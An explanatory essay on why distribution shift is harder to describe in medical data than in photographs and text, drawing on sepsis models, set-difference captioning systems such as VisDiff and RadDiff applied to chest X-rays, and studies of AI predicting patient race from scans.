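# Why distribution shift is harder to describe in healthcare than in natural images and text, and what domain knowledge is needed to characterise it

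## Distribution shift and what it means to describe one

A machine-learning model learns statistical patterns from its training data. Distribution shift is a difference between that data and the data the model receives in use. In medicine, some difference is almost certain. Developers tend to train a model on records from one or a few hospitals, and other hospitals then use it on patients who are older or sicker, with equipment from another manufacturer and staff who order different tests.

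Sepsis prediction is a good example. Sepsis is an uncontrolled response to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, so hundreds of US hospitals run software that recalculates every inpatient's risk every 15 minutes. Suppose Hospital A trains such a model on its own records and Hospital B installs it. Sepsis models have had uneven results when used at new hospitals. Their performance is usually measured by the AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 across outside evaluations of the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, a product of the medical-records company Epic Systems.

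The second version performs better, but its performance still varies between health systems. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems and reported AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92, even though every site had first tuned the model on its own historical records. The score threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory. In *Auto-MD-bench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026), AI agents built models for 15 medical prediction tasks. Five of these tasks tested the models on patients from another cohort, hospital or period, and performance varied substantially from one such shift to another.

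Hospital data come in four main types: scans such as X-rays and MRI; coded records, which store diagnoses, drugs, procedures and bills as standard codes; time series such as heart rate or repeated blood tests; and the free-text notes that clinicians write. A sepsis model works mostly from coded records and time series. None of these is a neutral sample of the patient. Adibi, Cao and colleagues (2025) note in *Recent Advances, Applications and Open Challenges in Machine Learning for Health* that doctors typically send only suspected cases for an MRI and order a blood test when they see a need for it. They also report an estimate from researchers who work with public hospital datasets that up to half of the variables, once processed for machine learning, might have wrong definitions or interpretations. Without specialist training, people can recognise a deer in a photograph but can tell much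 less from a column of lactate values.

### Three ways for a distribution to change

Write X for the inputs (everything in the record that the model uses) and Y for the outcome (sepsis or no sepsis). The joint distribution P(X,Y) states how often each combination of inputs and outcome occurs. It splits into two factors in either of two ways:

$$P(X,Y) = P(Y\mid X)\,P(X) = P(X\mid Y)\,P(Y)$$

The first version combines the distribution of patients who arrive, P(X), with the probability of sepsis given a patient's record, P(Y|X). The second combines the sepsis rate, P(Y), with the distribution of records among patients with and without sepsis, P(X|Y). The standard types of shift differ in which factor changes.

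| Shift | What changes | What stays fixed | Clinical instance | Photographic instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X) | P(Y\|X) | Hospital A trained on younger patients; Hospital B treats older ones | Wildlife pictures arrive from a camera at a new site, with new backgrounds and light |
| Label shift | P(Y) | P(X\|Y) | Sepsis is commoner at B but produces the same signs | Deer become rarer but look the same |
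| Concept shift | P(Y\|X) | P(X), in the pure case | B applies a different definition of sepsis | Zoologists split a species in two, so an old picture gets a new name |

The wildlife case is a real research problem. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) includes 203,029 photographs from 323 automatic cameras in the same benchmark as 455,954 tissue-slide images from five hospitals. In both cases, a model must work on images from a camera or hospital that was absent from training.

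Label shift is the easiest of these to correct. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021) explain in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* that Bayes' rule corrects the model's probabilities without retraining. The correction multiplies the model's odds by the ratio of the new base odds to the old. In the study by Wong and colleagues, sepsis rates at the four health systems ranged from 2.2% to 7.1%. If the systems with the lowest and highest rates differed in nothing else, a patient with a 10% risk at the first would have a risk of about 27% at the second.

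They surely differ in other ways, though, and a changed sepsis rate does not have to mean label shift. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, labelled 198,494 encounters at one Massachusetts health system under three common definitions: one used in clinical research, one in US hospital quality reporting and one in public-health surveillance. The sepsis rate was 2.9%, 1.2% and 2.0% respectively, and the same model's AUROC was 0.89, 0.94 and 0.85. The patients and their records were the same each time, so P(X) cannot have changed; only the rule that turns a record into a label did. An analyst who saw only the three rates could easily conclude that the patients had become healthier.

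Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) say in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* that several factors usually change at once in healthcare, so pure cases are rare. They also list a case missing from the table, in which P(Y) stays the same but P(X|Y) changes, for example because different imaging equipment makes the same disease look different.

### Detecting, measuring, describing, explaining

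Suppose recorded body temperatures are slightly lower at Hospital B than at Hospital A. Detecting this shift means establishing that the two sets of readings come from different distributions. Measuring it means putting a number on the distance between those distributions. Describing it means stating what differs in terms a person can act on, such as "readings are 0.2 °C lower on every ward, at every age". Finding its cause means learning that B switched to a different thermometer. People often confuse these four tasks, but success at one does not guarantee success at the next.

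Detection is the most developed. The standard tool is the two-sample test, which Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, set up as a choice between two hypotheses:

$$H_0: p(x) = q(x) \qquad\text{against}\qquad H_A: p(x) \neq q(x)$$

Here p is the distribution behind the training data and q the one behind the new data. For a single variable such as temperature, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test works as follows. For every temperature z, compute the share of readings below z at each hospital, F_A(z) and F_B(z). The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

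$$D = \sup_z \,|F_A(z) - F_B(z)|$$

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of readings came from one distribution. Suppose 45% of readings at A and 55% at B fall below 37.0 °C, and this is the widest gap, so D = 0.10. With 100 readings from each hospital, the p-value is about 0.70, too high to raise concern. With 2,000 from each, the same gap gives a p-value of about 0.000000004. A tiny p-value therefore does not show that a shift is large, because it depends as much on the number of readings as on the size of the gap.

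It carries still less information about what changed. The null hypothesis is one exact statement, that the distributions are equal, and the alternative is everything else. Rejecting the first leaves every possible difference on the table. At least three stories fit the lower temperatures at B:

- B's thermometers read low.
- B's patients have fewer fevers.
- Nurses at B take everyone's temperature, while nurses at A mostly take it when a patient looks feverish.

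All three could produce the same recorded readings, and therefore the same D and p-value, but they call for different responses. In the first case, the thermometers need recalibrating. In the second, the readings are right and the model may need no change. In the third, the patients may be no different, but the existence of a reading now means something else.

A large p-value is weak evidence that no shift has occurred, because the result depends on what the analyst chose to compare. Tests on raw images work poorly, so researchers first reduce each image to a few numbers. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) compared such tests on mammograms from different scanners in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*. With 250 exams, a test on the diagnostic model's outputs detected a change in the mix of scanners only 25% of the time. Tests on richer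 summaries of the image detected it at least 80% of the time, unless the network that produced the summaries had random weights.

*Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts* (Kulinski and Inouye, 2022) defines a description of a shift as a map T that moves the old data onto the new and that a person can understand. The simplest map adds the difference in means to every point, T(x) = x + (μ_new − μ_old). In the temperature example, it subtracts 0.2 °C from every reading. This is the usual practice for tabular data, but it can miss a great deal. A more serious problem is that many maps fit the same shift. Another map could leave nine in ten temperature readings unchanged, lower the rest by a large amount, and produce the same distribution. The uniform drop suggests a faulty thermometer, whereas a large drop in a few readings suggests fewer fevers.

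Kulinski and Inouye narrow the choice by preferring maps that move the data as little as possible, and by allowing changes in only a few variables, or one fixed change for each of a few groups. These sensible preferences make a description readable but don't guarantee that it is true, and Kulinski and Inouye expect people to choose the set of allowed maps from the context. For images, where readable maps are hard to find, they propose showing a person before-and-after pairs of pictures, which works if the person can see what changed.

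Identifying the cause of a shift is a further step. Butler and colleagues open with a hypothetical version of the sepsis story, in which a model fails at a second hospital and investigators notice that the input data differ. They try importance weighting, which gives more weight to training patients who resemble the new ones, but it barely helps. They later discover that the two hospitals' monitoring equipment produces different data for the same patient, and calibration fixes the problem. A wrong guess about the cause can also do damage. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that a correction meant for label shift may badly distort a model's probabilities when the real change is in the images.

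Real cases tend to be harder to explain. In April 2020 the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts after nurses reported too many of them. According to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, the arrival of COVID-19 patients could have shifted the data, but even accurate alerts can disrupt a hospital that is short of resources. Wong and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the variation between their four health systems, including more complex patients at the specialist centres and differences in how quickly each site runs a basic blood count, but their study was not designed to separate them. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026), in *dashi*, say that the theory of the shift types is well established but that accessible tools for analysing them are lacking.

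### The claim from the 2023 roundtable

The idea that medicine is a special case comes from a roundtable at Machine Learning for Health, a research symposium held in New Orleans in December 2023. *Recent Advances, Applications and Open Challenges in Machine Learning for Health* (Jeong, Jabbour and colleagues, 2024) is the write-up. In their background text, the chairs of the table on generalizability compare medical data with photographs and everyday text, and judge that shifts in medical data are "far more difficult to describe without domain knowledge". Domain knowledge here means what clinicians and other health workers know about disease, equipment, recording and treatment that is not in the dataset. The chairs add that the Bayes error may be significant and hard to measure, for instance because of poor data quality.

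The Bayes error is the lowest error any model could reach with the given inputs and labels. If two patients have identical records and only one develops sepsis, no model can be right about both. Under distribution shift, a model may do worse at Hospital B only because B's patients are harder to predict from their records. To distinguish this from a fault in the model, we need to estimate the Bayes error, which we cannot observe directly.

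Participants in the discussion thought that measuring the divergence between two datasets was feasible but that interpreting the shift was much harder. Some thought that foundation models, which are very large models trained on broad data, would solve the problem because nothing would be new to them. Others replied that new drugs and diseases keep appearing, and that a change in clinical guidelines would still cause such a model to make errors. Several participants had asked clinicians to suggest likely sources of shift, but mostly to check decisions that machine-learning specialists had already made. The group could not agree on which training and deployment settings are most common in practice, or on any one method for making models robust. They agreed unanimously only that practitioners must thoroughly understand how their training data compare with the population they intend to serve.

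The claim that distribution shift is harder to describe in healthcare is the informed opinion of people who build these models. The symposium gave its roundtables two 25-minute slots. The chairs cite one study for the difficulty of description, in which models recognised patients' race from medical images where experts could not, and one 2018 paper for the Bayes error. For the claim that interpretation is the hard part, they cite Kulinski and Inouye, whose argument is about data in general. It suggests that interpretation is hard everywhere, including for photographs, but doesn't show that it is harder in medicine. Testing that properly would require comparing the same description task on photographs, everyday text and medical data, with and without help from someone who knows the clinic.

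## Software that describes shifts in words, on photographs, X-rays and clinical notes

The closest thing to such a test comes from software that compares two datasets and describes in words how they differ. Researchers developed it for text and photographs, then applied almost the same design to chest X-rays, so comparing the versions can show where a description depends on knowledge of the subject.

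In *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language*, Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give a program two sets of images, A and B, and have it produce a phrase that is true of more images in A than in B. They call this task set difference captioning. They based the design of their system, VisDiff, on two programs for text, D3 (2022) and D5 (2023), in which Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues used language models to describe how one collection of writing differs from another. Zhu, Liang and Zou (2022) had tried something similar with images in *GSCLIP*, but their program could only pick from a fixed bank of phrases.

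### Proposing differences, then checking them

VisDiff works in two stages because no model in 2023 could reliably reason about thousands of images at once. The first stage generates candidate differences from a small sample, and the second tests them against all the images.

1. The program draws 20 images at random from each set.
2. BLIP-2, a captioning model, writes a short caption for each of the 40 images.
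3. GPT-4 reads the two lists of captions and suggests ten things that are more likely to be true of A than of B.
4. The program repeats these steps twice with fresh samples, which gives up to 30 candidates.
5. CLIP, a model that represents images and phrases as vectors in the same space, measures how well each candidate fits every image in both full sets.
6. The program ranks the candidates by how well they separate A from B, and drops any whose fit does not differ significantly between the two.

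The basic score for a candidate c is the difference between its average fit in the two sets:

$$s_c = \mathbb{E}_{x\in A}[v(x,c)] - \mathbb{E}_{x\in B}[v(x,c)]$$

Here v(x,c) measures how well the phrase c fits an image x, which CLIP computes as the cosine of the angle between their vectors. If "a dog on grass" has an average fit of 0.30 with the images in A and 0.22 with those in B, then s = 0.08. VisDiff ranks phrases by a related score, the AUROC, which here is the probability that a phrase fits a random image from A better than a random image from B. Dunlap and colleagues found that the AUROC ranked the candidates slightly better than s did.

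To grade such a program, researchers need shifts whose correct description they already know, so Dunlap and colleagues built 187 pairs of image sets. For 150 of them, GPT-4 wrote two phrases that differed in one respect, and a Bing image search supplied 100 pictures for each phrase. An easy pair might show dogs and cats playing in a park, while a hard pair might show sushi topped with salmon and sushi topped with tuna. GPT-4 also graded the answers, giving one point for a match and half a point for a partial match. VisDiff's first-ranked answer (top-1) scored 88% on the easy pairs, 75% on the medium ones and 61% on the hard ones. The best of its first five answers (top-5) scored 99%, 86% and 80%.

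VisDiff also found a difference that nobody had planted, between ImageNet and ImageNetV2. ImageNet is a standard collection of labelled photographs, and ImageNetV2 is a later attempt to reproduce it by the same procedure. Models trained on ImageNet are 11–14% less accurate on ImageNetV2, for reasons that had remained unclear. VisDiff's top-ranked description of the difference was "photos taken from Instagram". Dunlap and colleagues then checked the upload dates and found that the ImageNetV2 images dated from 2012 to 2014, after the collection of ImageNet had ended, which fits the description. It is still a conjecture that Instagram-style pictures caused the loss of accuracy.

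The method relies on conditions that everyday photographs happen to meet. The captions have to mention a difference for GPT-4 to find it. VisDiff could not distinguish cupcakes topped with buttercream from those topped with fondant, because BLIP-2's captions were too generic. CLIP then has to detect the concept reliably across the full image sets. CLIP did badly with precise locations, such as a plant to the left of a couch.

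Someone also has to judge whether the answer is right, which most people can do with photographs. Dunlap and colleagues gave annotators a short tutorial and asked them to write down the differences themselves. In 76% of cases, the official answer matched one the annotator had written, and annotators accepted 96% of the official answers as correct once they saw them.

### The same design on chest X-rays

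*RadDiff* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts VisDiff to radiology. It uses a public collection of chest X-rays, each with a radiologist's written report. GPT-4o read sample reports and suggested 150 pairs of patient groups to compare. Radiologists reviewed these for clinical usefulness and graded their difficulty, which left 57 pairs. A keyword search and a language model then used the reports to sort X-rays into the groups, because "pleural effusion" (fluid around the lung) is much easier to find in a report than in an image.

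On these pairs, VisDiff scored 1.75%. The full medical system, RadDiff, scored 47% overall, with 61% on the easy pairs, 48% on the medium ones and 23% on the hard ones. The table shows the score after Shen and colleagues added each part of RadDiff in turn.

| Version | Top-1 | Top-5 | Anywhere on the list | Top-1, hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisDiff | 1.8% | 3.5% | 28.9% | 0% |
| + captions from CheXagent, trained on chest X-rays | 9.6% | 30.7% | 78.1% | 7.7% |
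| + ranking by CheXzero, a chest X-ray counterpart of CLIP | 28.9% | 57.9% | 78.1% | 7.7% |
| + instructions reworded for radiology | 29.8% | 62.3% | 84.2% | 7.7% |
| + X-rays shown alongside their captions | 33.3% | 63.2% | 86.8% | 0% |
| + further rounds that start from the ten best answers so far | 45.6% | 65.8% | 86.0% | 19.2% |
| + zooming in on the relevant regions (full RadDiff) | 47.4% | 67.5% | 90.4% | 23.1% |

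With general-purpose captions, the correct difference was missing from VisDiff's entire list for about seven pairs in ten. With CheXagent's captions, the list included it 78% of the time, but CLIP still ranked it first only about 10% of the time. When Shen and colleagues replaced CLIP with CheXzero, the top-1 score tripled even though the list got no better. The general models had therefore failed both to name the finding and to recognise it in the images when another model named it.

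Medically trained models and radiology instructions account for 28 of the 46 points between VisDiff and RadDiff on the top-1 score, and for 59 of the 64 points on the top-5 score. The later additions mostly moved a correct answer from somewhere in the top five to first place. (These shares depend somewhat on the order in which Shen and colleagues added the parts.)

On the hard pairs, however, the medical models raised the top-1 score from zero to only one pair in 13, and most of the remaining gain came from the extra rounds and the zooming. Shen and colleagues also tried replacing CheXagent's captions with the radiologists' real reports. The overall score rose only from 47% to 51%, but the score on the hard pairs rose from 23% to 42%. CheXagent seems to be an adequate substitute for a radiologist only when the finding is obvious.

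The ablation is better evidence for the roundtable's claim than any comparison with photographs. Shen and colleagues kept the X-rays, language model and marking the same, and adding medical knowledge raised the top-1 score from under 2% to about 30% before they added anything else. Describing photographs takes domain knowledge too, such as how to tell salmon from tuna, but any general-purpose model picks that up from the web. The version of CLIP in VisDiff learned from about two billion captioned web images, so it specialises in the kind of pictures people post online. Expert descriptions of X-rays are presumably much scarcer on the web.

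Even a medically trained system can miss clinically important details. In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, the patients in group A had a dense consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material in place of air) in the upper lobe of the right lung. After several rounds of refinement, RadDiff's leading answer was "large, bilateral consolidations", which correctly identified the type of finding but wrongly placed it in both lungs. This matters to clinicians because a single affected lobe and two affected lungs can suggest different diseases.

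Shen and colleagues then ran RadDiff on questions with no official answer. For one, they compared pneumonia patients who died in hospital with patients who survived, after matching the groups by age and sex. RadDiff reported more widespread lung disease and more tubes and catheters in the patients who died. Radiologists judged the findings meaningful and clinically consistent.

A reader with no medical background could easily think the catheters caused deaths, when they are mainly a sign that staff were treating very sick people. In another comparison, COVID-19 patients over 60 had more over-inflated, emphysema-like lungs than patients of 40 or under. Chronic lung disease is more common in older people with or without COVID-19, so the software's phrase may describe age more than infection. In both cases the phrase was reasonable, but the reader needed clinical knowledge to interpret it.

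### Can the two scores be compared?

VisDiff scored 88% on easy photographs and 1.75% on X-rays, but the two studies also differ in several ways unrelated to medicine, so the medical subject matter alone may not explain the gap.

One difference is that Shen and colleagues used GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, whereas the original VisDiff used GPT-4. This probably explains little. When Dunlap and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5 on photographs, the top-1 score fell from 88% to 81% on the easy pairs and from 61% to 60% on the hard ones. GPT-4.1-nano also did the marking for RadDiff, and the effect of this is harder to judge. In Dunlap and colleagues' tests, GPT-4's marks correlated with those of human annotators at 0.80, and GPT-3.5's at only 0.62. Shen and colleagues rely on earlier studies as evidence that this kind of marking is reliable. Marking errors could have raised or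 lowered the X-ray scores.

GPT-4 was told to write photographic pairs that differed in only one respect, but the X-rays come from real patients, in whom findings often occur together. One hard pair compares patients with raised pressure in the veins of the lungs with patients whose pressure is normal. RadDiff's leading answers were fluid around the lungs and "pulmonary edema and fluid overload". Raised venous pressure often causes both, so these answers may well be true of the patients with raised pressure, even though they don't match the official answer.

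This is partly a flaw in the benchmark, but it is also a reason medical shifts are hard to describe. A change in one disease brings many visible changes with it, and someone has to know which of them belong together.

Two of the 13 hard pairs contrast a finding that has worsened with one that has not, a difference that a single image can't show. A radiologist can tell by comparing the image with the patient's previous X-ray.

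The experiment with real reports gives a rough idea of how much these problems lower the score. Those reports had been used to define the groups, so they almost necessarily contained the answer. The system still ranked it first for only 51% of the pairs, although it listed it somewhere for 91%. Much of the gap between RadDiff's 47% and a perfect score must therefore come from choosing among several candidates, and from the official wording, more than from difficulty in reading X-rays.

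The sample is also small. With only 57 pairs, chance alone could move a score of 47% by about 13 points either way, and the figures for hard pairs are much less certain. The top-5 score on the hard pairs was 54% when Shen and colleagues fed back the five best answers between rounds, and 31% when they fed back ten.

These problems make RadDiff's exact scores unreliable, but they are too small to explain VisDiff's near-total failure. They also do not affect the rise in scores when medical models replaced general ones on the same pairs.

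### Clinical notes, tables and signals

Clinical notes should be easier for a program like this, because they are already in words and need no captions. In *Interpreting Dataset Shift in Clinical Notes*, Vaez-Ghaemi, Jia and Agrawal (2026) created artificial shifts using real notes, so they knew the correct answers. Some shifts changed a binary feature, which a patient either has or lacks. Others changed a continuous one (age would be an example). Their program, SIReNs, explains a shift by selecting representative notes from each dataset. It recovered obvious binary shifts well but struggled with subtler ones. On continuous shifts, it did much worse than an ideal explanation built using the true answer.

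A likely reason is that no single note can represent a small change in a continuous quantity. If the average age rises from 64 to 67, nearly every note from the new dataset could have come from the old one. SIReNs also gives its reader two small sets of notes and leaves them to work out how the sets differ. Two patients' notes differ in many ways, most of which a nurse or doctor will quickly dismiss. But SIReNs is a general-purpose method, so we can't tell from its results how much better a medically trained version would perform.

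Shifts in tables are hard to describe because too many columns change at once, even though every column has a name. *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* compared three intensive-care datasets, two at a time, on 48 measurements that vary during a patient's stay. In each comparison, between 18 and 29 of the measurements differed significantly in all four of mean, variance, minimum and maximum. *Exploring multi-site dataset shifts in electronic health records using time series features* extends this kind of testing to how measurements change over time, and shows which of five institutions vary most.

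An analyst who receives such a list knows which columns have shifted but still has no description of the shift. Twenty altered measurements might have twenty separate causes or a single shared one, such as a unit that admits sicker patients.

Babbar, Guo and Rudin (2025), in *What is Different Between These Datasets?*, offer several ways to produce something shorter and more useful. One of them looks for the patients responsible for a difference. Suppose the lactate level is a strong predictor of sepsis at Hospital A and a weak one at Hospital B. The method works roughly as follows:

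1. Fit a large set of decision trees, all nearly as accurate as the best one. Equally good models can disagree about which variables matter, so a single tree could mislead.
2. Measure how important each variable is across the whole set of trees, separately for each hospital.
3. Find the K patients whose removal would bring the two hospitals' importance scores closest together.
4. Look at what those patients have in common.

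The software carries out the first three steps, but the fourth needs a person, who in a hospital must have clinical training. The K patients might be just out of heart surgery, when lactate can rise without any infection. A clinician would see that quickly, while a data analyst might see only a group of older men with long operations on their records.

This approach requires each column to mean something on its own, and a single pixel or the voltage of a heart trace at one instant does not. For images and signals, Babbar and colleagues use prototypes, which are typical examples from the data. An explanation then consists of a picture and a statement such as "Dataset B contains fewer examples that look like this". Their case studies include mammograms and cardiac signals. If the picture is a photograph of a deer, the explanation is complete, but a reader who cannot interpret heart traces could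 look at two seconds of one and still not know what dataset B has fewer of.

Babbar and colleagues also find limits in Kulinski and Inouye's approach, which describes a shift as a map from the old data to the new. They write that it can explain only shifts in averages, of a whole dataset or of clusters within it, and that it needs two datasets of the same size. Suppose half of the temperature readings at Hospital B rose by 0.5 °C and the other half fell by 0.5 °C. The overall average would stay the same, so a map that adds the difference in averages would add nothing and show no shift.

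Concept shift needs a different tool, because the columns may look the same. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* introduces SGShift, which searches a table for the few variables whose changed relation to the outcome can account for a model's loss of performance. This is closer to a description that someone can act on. If SGShift identified lactate, the hospital would know where to look, but it would still have to find out whether the laboratory had changed its equipment or doctors had changed when they ordered the test.

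### Stronger models and rarer differences

Language models have improved a great deal since GPT-4.1-nano, so RadDiff's scores may understate what software can do now. Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets*, rebuilt VisDiff's two stages with recent open models and tested them on road scenes. When the program passed images directly to the model, its top-1 score was 73% on pictures from the web and 56% on pictures cut from car-camera footage, which are often dark, blurred or low in resolution. Some differences in that footage are hard for people too, such as the difference between a parked car and one that has stopped with its driver inside.

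Footage from a car, like an X-ray, differs from the web pictures on which general models mostly train, but models lose only some of their score on it. Unfamiliar images alone therefore seem unlikely to explain the fall to 1.75% on X-rays. The comparison is rough because the benchmarks and models again differ.

Truetsch and colleagues also found that recent models did about as well with the images themselves as with captions, whereas VisDiff in 2023 did better with captions. Using the images directly ought to help with X-rays, where general-purpose captions were the first thing to fail. In RadDiff, though, showing the X-rays alongside the captions added only 3.5 points.

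Both the old and the new systems have trouble with differences that affect only a few images. In most benchmark pairs, almost every image in one set has the feature and almost none in the other does. VisDiff tolerates some mixing, but its top-1 score on hard pairs fell from 63% to 49% when Dunlap and colleagues swapped three in ten images between the sets. Truetsch and colleagues diluted both sets with unrelated images. Accuracy held up until about half of the images were unrelated, then dropped quickly, and no version could reliably describe very rare differences.

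The sampling step explains much of this. Ambulances make up 42 of the 784,444 vehicle annotations in one of the driving datasets, so a program that draws 20 images in each of three rounds has about a 0.3% chance of drawing any of them. Shifts between hospitals are rarely that sparse, but the groups are seldom pure. If 12% of patients at Hospital A and 8% at Hospital B have fluid around the lungs, 60 X-rays from each would contain about seven cases from A and five from B. Neither a person nor a language model could distinguish that difference from chance. RadDiff's benchmark contains only pure groups, so its 47% is probably higher than it would be for a comparison between two real hospitals.

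A strong model can also describe a difference that does not exist. Truetsch and colleagues tested a version without the separate ranking stage, in which one model received 100 images from each set and wrote and ranked its own answers. When they shuffled the two sets together completely, leaving no statistical difference between them, the model still named the original difference 35% of the time, apparently because it detected two kinds of picture in the mixture and treated them as the two sets. A separate check against the full data prevents this, but it requires a model with knowledge of the subject, which for chest X-rays was CheXzero.

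Checking the program's answers by hand is also easier outside medicine. Truetsch and colleagues compared pedestrians in Singapore and Boston and confirmed all eight of the program's leading answers using the dataset's own labels and public statistics. For example, the answer that Singapore's pedestrians wore more T-shirts is consistent with the cities' average temperatures, 27.8 °C in Singapore and 11.0 °C in Boston. Shen and colleagues needed radiologists to check the answers about the pneumonia patients.

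Other recent projects address related problems. *CCDiff* (Bisht, Li and colleagues) aims to reduce the cost of comparing image sets by relying less on language models. *CT-ΔBench* (2026) tests whether models can report what has changed between CT scans of the same patient. The model in *A Vision-language Framework for Comparative Reasoning in Radiology* (2026) describes how two images differ in a clinical feature that the user names. This helps a radiologist who already knows what to look for, but an analyst with an unexplained shift between hospitals does not know which feature to name.

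None of these studies scores the same current model on both photographs and X-rays, so we don't know whether the gap has narrowed. It may well have, since VisDiff failed largely because its captioner and its version of CLIP had learned so little about X-rays, and newer general models may have learned more. Running late-2026 models on Shen and colleagues' 57 pairs would be an inexpensive way to find out.

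The benchmark leaves out an important class of shifts, those that radiologists cannot see or do not consider worth writing down. GPT-4o proposed the pairs after reading sample reports, radiologists approved them, and the wording of the reports decided which X-rays went into which group. A change in how a hospital's scanner processes images could not have entered the benchmark unless a report mentioned it, so even a perfect score would not show that RadDiff can describe such a change. Shen and colleagues did try RadDiff on differences of this kind, in X-rays from patients of different races, but they had no official answer to mark it against.

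## Signals in medical images that clinicians cannot see

The roundtable's chairs based their claim partly on *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), in which Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained standard image classifiers to predict a patient's race from scans. The classifiers predicted race almost perfectly from chest X-rays, although radiologists know of no visible sign of race in these images.

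### Predicting race from X-rays

The study used nine datasets. Three contain chest X-rays from Boston (MIMIC-CXR), Stanford (CheXpert) and Emory University in Atlanta, and together cover about 209,000 patients. The other six contain chest CT scans, mammograms, and X-rays of the hand and neck. Gichoya and colleagues compared patients who reported their race as Asian, Black or White. They treat race as a social category, not a genetic one.

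In the study by Gichoya and colleagues, the main chest X-ray models had AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.99 on new patients from the same collection as their training data, and 0.91 to 0.98 on X-rays from a hospital that had supplied no training data. A CT model scored 0.96 on its own dataset and 0.87 and 0.90 on two others. A mammogram model scored 0.81.

There is less evidence about whether humans can identify race from scans. Gichoya and colleagues describe "a widely held, but tacit, belief among radiologists" that this is almost impossible, but they report no experiment in which radiologists tried. The belief is probably right, since nobody has proposed a visible sign of race to look for.

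They then tested possible explanations one at a time. Body-mass index alone predicted race poorly, with an AUROC of 0.55, and the image models still scored 0.92 to 0.99 among patients with similar body-mass index, so body size did not explain the result. Most of the other explanations failed in the same way.

| Possible explanation | Test | AUROC for race |
|---|---|---|
| Breast tissue | Predict race from breast density alone | 0.54 |
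| | Predict race from breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Disease | Predict race from the diagnostic labels alone | 0.52–0.61 |
| | Give the image model only X-rays with no finding | 0.91–0.95 |
| Several factors together | Predict race from age, sex, disease and body build | 0.64–0.65 |
| Bone density | Clip the brightest parts of the image, where bone appears | 0.95–0.96 |
| Average brightness of tissues | Predict race from brightness alone | 0.50 |
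| One region of the image | Cover the areas that seemed to matter most to the model | 0.67 or more |

Some of these tests are weaker than they look. A diagnostic label may record that a patient has an enlarged heart but not the heart's exact shape, which the image model can measure. Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge that clipping may have left some bone in the picture. A model trained on data with an equal mix of diseases in each racial group scored only 0.75, which fits less neatly with the other results, although equalising the groups may have left it with far fewer images to learn from.

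The study also used filters to split the images into coarse shading (low frequencies) and fine detail (high frequencies). Models trained only on the shading kept working until the blur was severe. Those trained only on the detail kept working even when the images were so degraded that the radiologists among the authors could not tell they were X-rays. Models did better than chance even on images of 4 × 4 pixels. With the images divided into a 3 × 3 grid, removing any one square made little difference, and one square alone was usually enough for almost full performance.

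Training on one scanner model or one hospital site did not remove the ability either. Gichoya and colleagues could not identify any image-based covariate that explained the result, though they allow that a combination of many features could be partly responsible.

### Where the signal might come from

Failing to find a cause does not show that the signal is anatomical. Gichoya and colleagues argue that it does not come from differences in how staff take the images, partly because the models worked across hospitals. They add that in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, staff imaged everyone in the same places by the same process, "presumably independently of race". Much of the later dispute is about whether the imaging was independent of race.

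In a 2024 study, William Lotter examined how acquisition settings affect the recognition of race from X-rays. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) reports that technical parameters such as the view contributed heavily. The view depends on the direction of the beam, which normally passes from back to front if the patient can stand. Patients too ill to stand usually have a front-to-back X-ray, often taken at the bedside with a portable machine. The front-to-back view makes the heart look larger. If one group arrives sicker, more of its X-rays will be taken front to back.

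Gichoya and colleagues' tests do not rule this out. Restricting the data to one scanner does not control for the patient's position or the exposure. Success at a second hospital rules out quirks of the first, but not practices that both share. Lotter found that acquisition contributes to the signal, but did not show that it accounts for all of it.

The brightness of a chest x-ray alone might be enough to identify a patient's race. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) investigated this in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, and Sutariya and Petersen report that a count of how many pixels have each shade of grey, which contains no information about shapes, was enough to identify race. This doesn't settle whether the signal comes from the body or the exposure settings, because both affect the greys.

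Results differ for heart ultrasound. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) trained models on ultrasound videos from Stanford and tested them there and at Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in Los Angeles. The models predicted sex fairly easily, with an AUROC of 0.93 at Stanford and 0.85 at Cedars-Sinai. For race, the AUROC was 0.71 to 0.74 at Stanford and 0.63 to 0.71 at Cedars-Sinai. Models trained at Cedars-Sinai on the same view of the heart reached only 0.54 to 0.60.

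A simple statistical model given only a list of each patient's other illnesses distinguished White from non-White patients with an AUROC of 0.62. Chronic kidney disease, for example, was more common in the Black group (41%) than in the White group (25%). A video model that recognises the effects of such illnesses on the heart could therefore predict race somewhat better than chance without detecting any other sign of it.

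Duffy and colleagues then varied how closely race was tied to sex in the training data. In one version, men made up half of both the White and non-White groups. In another, every White patient was male and every non-White patient female, so a model could predict race by recognising sex. They did the same with age. The AUROC for race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85, depending on how closely race was tied to age or sex. When they instead varied the racial mix and predicted age or sex, the results barely changed.

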